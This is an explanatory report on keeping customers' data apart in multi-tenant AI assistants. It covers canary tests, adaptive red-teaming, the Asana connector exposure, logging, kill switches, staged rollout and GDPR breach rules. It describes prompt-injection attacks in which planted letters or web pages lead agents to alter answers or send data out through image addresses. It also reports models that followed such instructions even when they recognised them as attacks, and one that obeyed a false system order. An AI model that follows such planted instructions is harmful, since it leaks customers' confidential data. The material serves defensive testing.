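Baig and colleagues compared two ways to restrict an assistant to one hotel's data. With a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, no leak occurred in 33 trials, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%, and more trials would narrow that estimate. When they instead removed the hotel parameter from the tool, as the good version of `get_payments` does with the tenant number, no call could name another hotel, regardless of the number of trials.

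Three methods suit claims about code:

- An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "a query without a verified tenant returns nothing". The developer can make the database function refuse any query that lacks a tenant.
- A static check examines the code without running it. Baig and colleagues used one to confirm that every tool reached the database through the function that adds the filter.
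- Fuzzing sends a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether an invariant breaks.

Fuzzing should include digits from other scripts. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their software accepted tenant numbers written in, for example, Arabic-Indic digits and converted them to ordinary ones, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. A fuzzer that tried only the digits 0 to 9 would have missed this fault.

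Even a proof about code depends on assumptions, such as correct labels and a database that applies its filters. The canary test is still necessary because it tests these assumptions on the running system. Baig and colleagues caution that their argument is not a machine-checked proof and that their static check covers only the version they analyzed.

The vendor can make these tests less dependent on the model by replacing it with a script that calls every tool with arbitrary values. This follows Baig and colleagues' assumption that an attacker fully controls what the model does. If the script can't reach another tenant's canary, a more obedient or more easily fooled model shouldn't be able to reach it through the same tools either.

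### What only an attack can measure

The script can't measure how often the real model follows a planted letter. To measure that, the vendor needs a red team (people or programs that attack the system on the vendor's behalf), and the team should use adaptive attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a current benchmark for agents that read web pages. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with a planted instruction and a copy without it. Most of the instructions came from real websites. The paper tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with the original instructions and then with a program revising them for up to 64 attempts.

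The original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95.41% (Kimi K2). Sonnet 5 was much harder to manipulate into changing something, such as a file or a message (7.90%), than into giving a false or altered answer (40.57%). These figures come from browsing agents and don't include the newest models, so they don't predict the rate for Alder's document assistant. The instructions came mostly from real websites, and the results confirm the gap that Nasr and colleagues found between fixed and adaptive attacks.

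The vendor can copy the paired design by giving the assistant the same claimant's letter with and without the planted instruction. If the assistant sends the canary in both cases, the instruction isn't the cause. The test should also use the assistant's normal work, because a model that can recognize an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction, the same model recognized that instruction as an attack when the researchers asked it separately.

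A useful test report includes the attackers' success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, and whether they could see the assistant's tool calls. It should also record separately whether the model followed the attackers' instructions, whether data left the session, and whether another tenant's data was involved. The vendor may have to accept that the model will follow some malicious instructions, but any failure involving another tenant's data is a fault in the boundary that the vendor can find and repair.

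### When to run the tests again

A clean result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The vendor should keep the two fake customers after the enterprise launch so that it can repeat the relevant tests whenever part of the system changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or standing instructions | Planted letters with the full number of attempts, and all tool probes |
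| New connector or tool | Checks on its parameters and credentials, probes from the wrong tenant, and planted text in every field it returns |
| New cache, or a change to how entries are labeled | Repeated and reworded questions, heavy load, revoked users and deleted files |
| New index, database or database version | All search probes, missing and wrong labels, revoked users and deleted files |

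A model update can change the test results even if the vendor hasn't changed its own code. In Baig and colleagues' tests, an older GPT model obeyed a false system order in all 18 trials, while three newer versions refused it in all 15. The next update could make the model more likely to obey. The test attacks need updating too. Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each contest because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date.

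Static checks and a small set of canary probes take little enough effort to run before every release. Baig and colleagues also compare their list of protected tables with the live database on every run, which exposed three incorrect entries. Red-team tests take more effort and can wait until one of the changes listed in the table occurs. Connectors also need probes on a fixed schedule because their makers can change them without notice.

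## What must be ready for the day isolation fails?

Even a vendor that repeats its tests after every change will miss some flaws, so it must be able to notice a leak, stop it and work out who received what. Asana had to do this in June 2025, less than five weeks after it released a connector for AI tools.

### The Asana exposure

On May 1, 2025, Asana released a server that let outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with a customer's projects and tasks through the Model Context Protocol. Customers had to opt in. On its web page, Asana called the server an "experimental beta tool" and warned of bugs, according to the trade publication CSO.

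On June 4, Asana found that the server could show one customer's data to users at another. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. On June 16, it notified every customer where anyone had used the connector, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes the notice. The server came back online on June 17. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the number of affected customers at about 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. The data at risk included project details, discussions and uploaded files.

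Asana told customers that no attacker was involved, and UpGuard reported no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana had acknowledged only that the bug could have exposed data, but some coverage went further. TechRadar wrote that the tool "was leaking data for a month", and the security company Adversa AI described data "bleeding between orgs".

Asana said the exposure was limited to data the connector's user had permission to see, but did not make clear which user it meant. It also offered each affected company a list of that company's users whose data others might have read. This suggests that the exposure depended on what those users could open, so a company whose finance director had tried the connector probably had more data at risk than one where only an intern had.

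Asana offered its post-mortem only on request and never published the cause, how it noticed the flaw or whether its logs showed any customer reading another's data. Outside commentators disagreed about the cause. One writing for SANS, a security training organization, blamed incomplete access control, which a test from the wrong tenant might have caught. Kellman Meghu, a consultant interviewed by CSO, blamed the protocol and argued that all such servers have the problem, which would include other vendors' connectors. When a supplier's outage disrupted the same server for three hours that November, Asana (2025) published the cause and the number of users affected, about 100.

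Asana's status page was also uninformative. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the notices, shows that Asana called the shutdown "maintenance" on June 5 and first mentioned a bug on June 16. An earlier warning would have let customers start checking their chat histories, though Asana may have needed those 11 days to work out whom to warn. The server was already offline, so warning customers sooner would hardly have helped an attacker.

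### Records that show who received what

Asana asked customers to look through what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs. A vendor with good records can do most of that search itself. For each request, the fictional vendor's log might contain lines like these:

```
request  session tenant  user   chunk    chunk's owner  sent to model
r-8841   birch           u-311  c-50112  birch          yes
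r-8841   birch           u-311  c-20977  alder          yes
r-8842   alder           u-074  c-20977  alder          yes
```

The second line records a leak. Searching for every line where the session's tenant differs from the chunk's owner shows which tenants were exposed, who received their data and which passages were involved. The investigator should look up each chunk's owner again from the original file, because a chunk labelled with the wrong owner would otherwise look normal in the log.

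The log needs similar lines for saved answers and memories that a session read, and for tool calls, including the values the model supplied and the owner of each record returned. For outgoing requests, it needs the full address and the machine that contacted it. The lines for outgoing requests may be the only trace of a planted letter that caused data to be sent out in an image address. They may also contain the stolen data, so few people should be able to read them.

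This kind of log can leave out nearly everything customers type. A store of complete prompts is itself a target, and customers often ask vendors to keep as few as possible. But without the full text, the vendor can tell that Alder's memo reached the model in a Birch session but not whether the answer quoted it, so it should assume that the user saw the memo. A compromise is to keep full text for a few days, encrypted under the tenant's own key, and longer only for sessions that set off an alarm. The vendor shouldn't count on its model provider to have the missing text, particularly if it has arranged for the provider to store nothing.

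Alder might also edit or delete the memo before anyone investigates. If the log records the version and a fingerprint of each chunk (a short code computed from its text), Alder can check the leaked passage against its own copy.

Vendors can keep logs without text much longer than prompts. With a 30-day limit, Asana's records on June 4 would have gone back only to May 5, missing the first four days of the exposure. Most vendors can afford to keep a year of records. If 200 tenants together make a million requests a day, each request produces 20 lines and each line takes 100 bytes, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year. The lines still identify people, so they need a deletion date too.

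### Alarms in the live system

The second check on search results raises an alarm when it removes another tenant's chunk, but it can't detect a wrong label. A canary can expose one because its marker is in the text itself. The two fake customers from the pre-release tests can stay in the live system, with canaries in documents on subjects that real customers often ask about. If a fault removes the tenant filter from one search in 10,000, a million searches a day would include 100 unfiltered ones. If each of those has a 1% chance of returning a canary, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, on the first day and 95% within three days. The software must also withhold any answer based on a canary, or a Birch user might mistake the fake insurer's price for a real one.

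An alert also has to show how far a problem extends. Monitoring alerted Asana's engineers to a backlog of delayed jobs on April 21, 2026, but they didn't recognize its full scope until April 23, according to Pingoru's *Asana Outage History*, which copies the company's status notices. For a possible leak, the alert could automatically run the search for mismatched tenants and include the result.

### Switches that turn off one part

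Asana could turn off its connector without shutting down the rest of its product. In June 2026, Salesforce noticed unusual activity in Klue's app after an intruder had stolen tokens belonging to Klue's customers. Salesforce likewise disabled only that app's connection, for all customers, until further notice (Salesforce, 2026).

The fictional vendor needs a separate off switch for each connector, tool, tenant and shared store. If a cache is mixing up answers, the vendor can turn it off, and the only effect on users is a longer wait. If one of Birch's accounts is attacking the system, the vendor can suspend that account or all of Birch while Alder keeps working. A read-only switch, which disables every tool that sends or changes anything, is useful when the team suspects a planted document but hasn't found it.

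Customers should also be able to turn off an assistant's access themselves. Asana lets customers on some plans allow or block individual AI clients, so an administrator who distrusts one assistant can block it without waiting for Asana.

Each switch has to work in ordinary code on the server, and the vendor should test it by trying to use the disabled feature. This matters because a switch can leave part of a feature running, as Rovo's web-search setting did when it left the tool for opening pages active. The switch must also stop scheduled jobs and conversations that are already open. Asana reset every connection to its server before bringing the server back, so each customer could decide whether to reconnect and had to do it by hand.

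The vendor should decide before an incident who may use the switches and how much evidence they need. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes a theft of source code in May 2026. Attackers began copying the code on May 14, and the security team learned of a ransom claim 43 hours later. The team took another nine hours to confirm the break-in, then under two hours to suspend or replace the credentials it knew were affected. This wasn't a failure of tenant isolation, but the same delays could occur in one. An engineer on night duty should be able to turn off a cache or a connector on suspicion alone, because an hour without it does far less harm than nine more hours of leaking.

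### Removing text that has already leaked

After the vendor turns off the faulty part, copies of Alder's memo may remain on Birch's side of the system in saved answers, conversations, memories, summaries or traces. If each item carries the number of the request that created it, the vendor can start from request r-8841 and find everything that came from it, including later answers that reused the first one. The vendor should then search Birch's stores for distinctive phrases from the memo, in case some feature saved a copy without the number.

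Before deleting anything, the vendor should put one copy of the evidence in a restricted store. Alder will want to know exactly what Birch received, which may be impossible to establish if the evidence has been deleted.

The vendor can't delete some copies itself. Asana's connector delivered data to other companies' assistants, which may have kept it in their own chat histories, so Asana had to ask customers to delete what didn't belong to them. The fictional vendor would have to ask Birch to do the same and confirm it in writing. Birch's analyst may still remember a price ceiling he has read, so Alder needs to hear about the leak before its next negotiating session.

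### Opening the assistant in stages

Asana's connector was optional and labeled beta, but the flaw had affected about 1,000 customers by the time Asana found it. Opting in lets customers decide whether to take a risk, but it doesn't limit how many of them are exposed to one another. With ten customers, one could receive another's data in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, and with 1,000 customers, in 999,000 ways.

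A vendor can limit the damage from an early mistake by admitting customers in stages.

| Stage | Who uses the assistant | What it may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two fake customers | Everything | The wrong-tenant tests pass, and the team has practiced using the switches and tracing a leak |
| 2 | Up to five consenting customers | Answer questions, with no tools that send or change things | Four weeks with every alarm explained |
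| 3 | More customers, in small groups | The same | The tests and alarms still work at the higher load |
| 4 | Customers who ask for actions | Send and change things, with approval | Each new tool passes its own tests and a trial with a few customers |

The four weeks and five customers are only examples. Alder and Birch shouldn't both be in the second stage, because a leak between two parties in a negotiation would do more harm than one between, say, an insurer and a shipping company. The fake customers can supply the overlapping documents that expose a faulty search.

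If a leak is confirmed, the vendor should move the affected feature back to the first stage for everyone. If nobody can explain an alarm, the vendor should at least stop new customers from joining. The vendor should write these conditions down before the launch, when no sales target depends on them.

Finding no leaks in the second stage is limited evidence that isolation works. Suppose five customers ask a total of 20,000 questions and the vendor's checks find no leak. Even if the checks missed nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leakage rate is about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 150 leaks daily.

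Changes to settings also need to be released in stages. In June 2025, one configuration change made Asana's whole application unavailable for 24 minutes. Asana had just divided its system into independent sections, which it calls cells, and began considering how to use them to release such changes more gradually. The fictional vendor could apply a new search setting to the fake customers first and to a few real ones a day later.

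### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. For patient records in the assistant, Birch is the controller and the vendor is its processor.

Article 28 requires a contract between Birch and the vendor. The vendor may use the records only on Birch's documented instructions, and needs Birch's authorization before it passes them to another processor, such as a model provider. If that provider fails to meet its duties, the vendor remains liable to Birch. The vendor must also delete or return the records when the service ends, and allow audits. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the protections work. Neither article prescribes a method for separating tenants, so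 a shared index can comply and a silo doesn't guarantee compliance.

Article 33 of the GDPR (*CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*) sets two deadlines for reporting a breach. The controller has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify its supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but has no fixed number of hours. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain the breach occurred. Birch would usually reach that point when the vendor tells it. If the vendor confirms on Monday morning that an Alder user received patient records, and tells Birch on Wednesday morning, Birch's 72 hours run until Saturday morning.

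Birch can't spend those hours waiting for a complete investigation. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* quotes the board's view that the full risk assessment can happen alongside the notification, with details to follow. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains that a company that decides it needn't notify must be able to demonstrate that there was no risk, and that it has to document the breach either way. Birch may have to report a leak that never happened unless the vendor's log can supply that proof, for instance by showing that the software withheld the records before they reached the model.

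Asana took 12 days to notify its customers. It hasn't published the facts needed to judge whether that was an undue delay under the GDPR, such as whether the exposed projects contained personal data and when Asana became reasonably certain of a breach.

These deadlines may change. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed to seek a rule requiring controllers to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The rule isn't law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. KIberblick expects that position in February 2027.

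The GDPR protects only personal data. If Birch's analyst obtains Alder's price ceiling and nothing else, these articles don't require the vendor to tell Alder, even though Alder could lose millions. Alder therefore needs a contract clause that requires notice when any of its data is exposed, sets a deadline in hours, and gives Alder a right to the relevant log lines. Cypress (2026), which makes software-testing tools, offers a useful model for the notice. After a breach at an outside analytics tool in August 2026, it notified affected organizations and kept one dated public page as its central record of the incident.

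The EU's AI Act adds little on isolation. Since August 2, 2026, new chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to mark generated content so that software can detect it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Stricter duties for high-risk uses, including some in insurance and employment, apply from December 2, 2027. Alder's assistant could fall under them if Alder used it to set individuals' health insurance premiums, but looking up a hospital's price in a contract is unlikely to count. The high-risk duties include logging and cybersecurity, which would help in an investigation, but no specific test of whether one tenant can reach another.

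### Certificates and questionnaires

Enterprise customers usually ask for outside evidence before they sign. The common documents answer different questions.

| Document | Who checks it | What it shows | What it leaves open about isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | An independent accountant | Suitable controls existed on one date | Whether they worked afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An independent accountant | The controls worked over a period, usually several months | Whether anyone tried to cross the tenant boundary |
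| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company has a working process for managing AI risks | Whether this product keeps tenants apart |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI questionnaire | Often only the vendor | Which of the Alliance's AI controls the vendor says it has | Whether the answers are true |

A SOC 2 report can contain good evidence on isolation if the vendor listed a relevant control, such as "every search filters by tenant", and the accountant tested it. Alder should read the system description to find out whether it does. The report may cover the vendor's older products but not the assistant, or a period before the assistant existed, and it may exclude the model provider. A list of exceptions is more informative than the overall opinion because it shows where controls failed during the period.

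ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for running an organization, with requirements for policies, risk assessments and oversight of suppliers. A certified vendor should have considered the risk of leaks between tenants and assigned somebody to deal with it, but it could still release a cache that lacks a tenant check.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix and a questionnaire based on it. The matrix builds on the Alliance's older list of cloud controls, which directly covers tenant separation, so it is closer to Alder's concern than the ISO standard. But a vendor can answer "yes" on the questionnaire about a filter it has never tested. Alder can ask for the test behind the answer, including the paths it covered, the number of attempts and the date.

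### Atlassian's commitments for Rovo

Atlassian collects its answers to such questions in a paper on Rovo's architecture, which customers download from a portal where they may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, by David Cross, the company's chief information security officer, lists what the paper covers.

Some of the commitments are specific enough to test. Rovo's agents are supposed to use the permissions of the person asking, never those of the person who built the agent. A customer can check this by having an administrator build an agent and a junior employee ask it for a restricted page. Customers can also limit Rovo to certain users, choose which outside tools it connects to, read audit logs and try it in a separate environment before a wider release.

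Other commitments cover less than they may seem to. The outside model providers don't store prompts or train on them, but that promise doesn't cover what Atlassian itself keeps in logs, caches or conversations. Permission checks are meant to stop employees from getting data they aren't allowed to see, but the planted file that PromptArmor used against Rovo worked with the victim's own permissions. The certifications include SOC 2 Type II, with ISO/IEC 42001 still in progress at the time of the announcement, but they can't confirm or rule out the unconfirmed report that one tenant could join another's Rovo session.

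Cross also says tenant isolation helps keep each customer's data from being exposed to other customers. A buyer could ask Atlassian what supports that statement, how soon it would report a failure, and whether its audit logs would show which of the buyer's documents had reached someone else's session.
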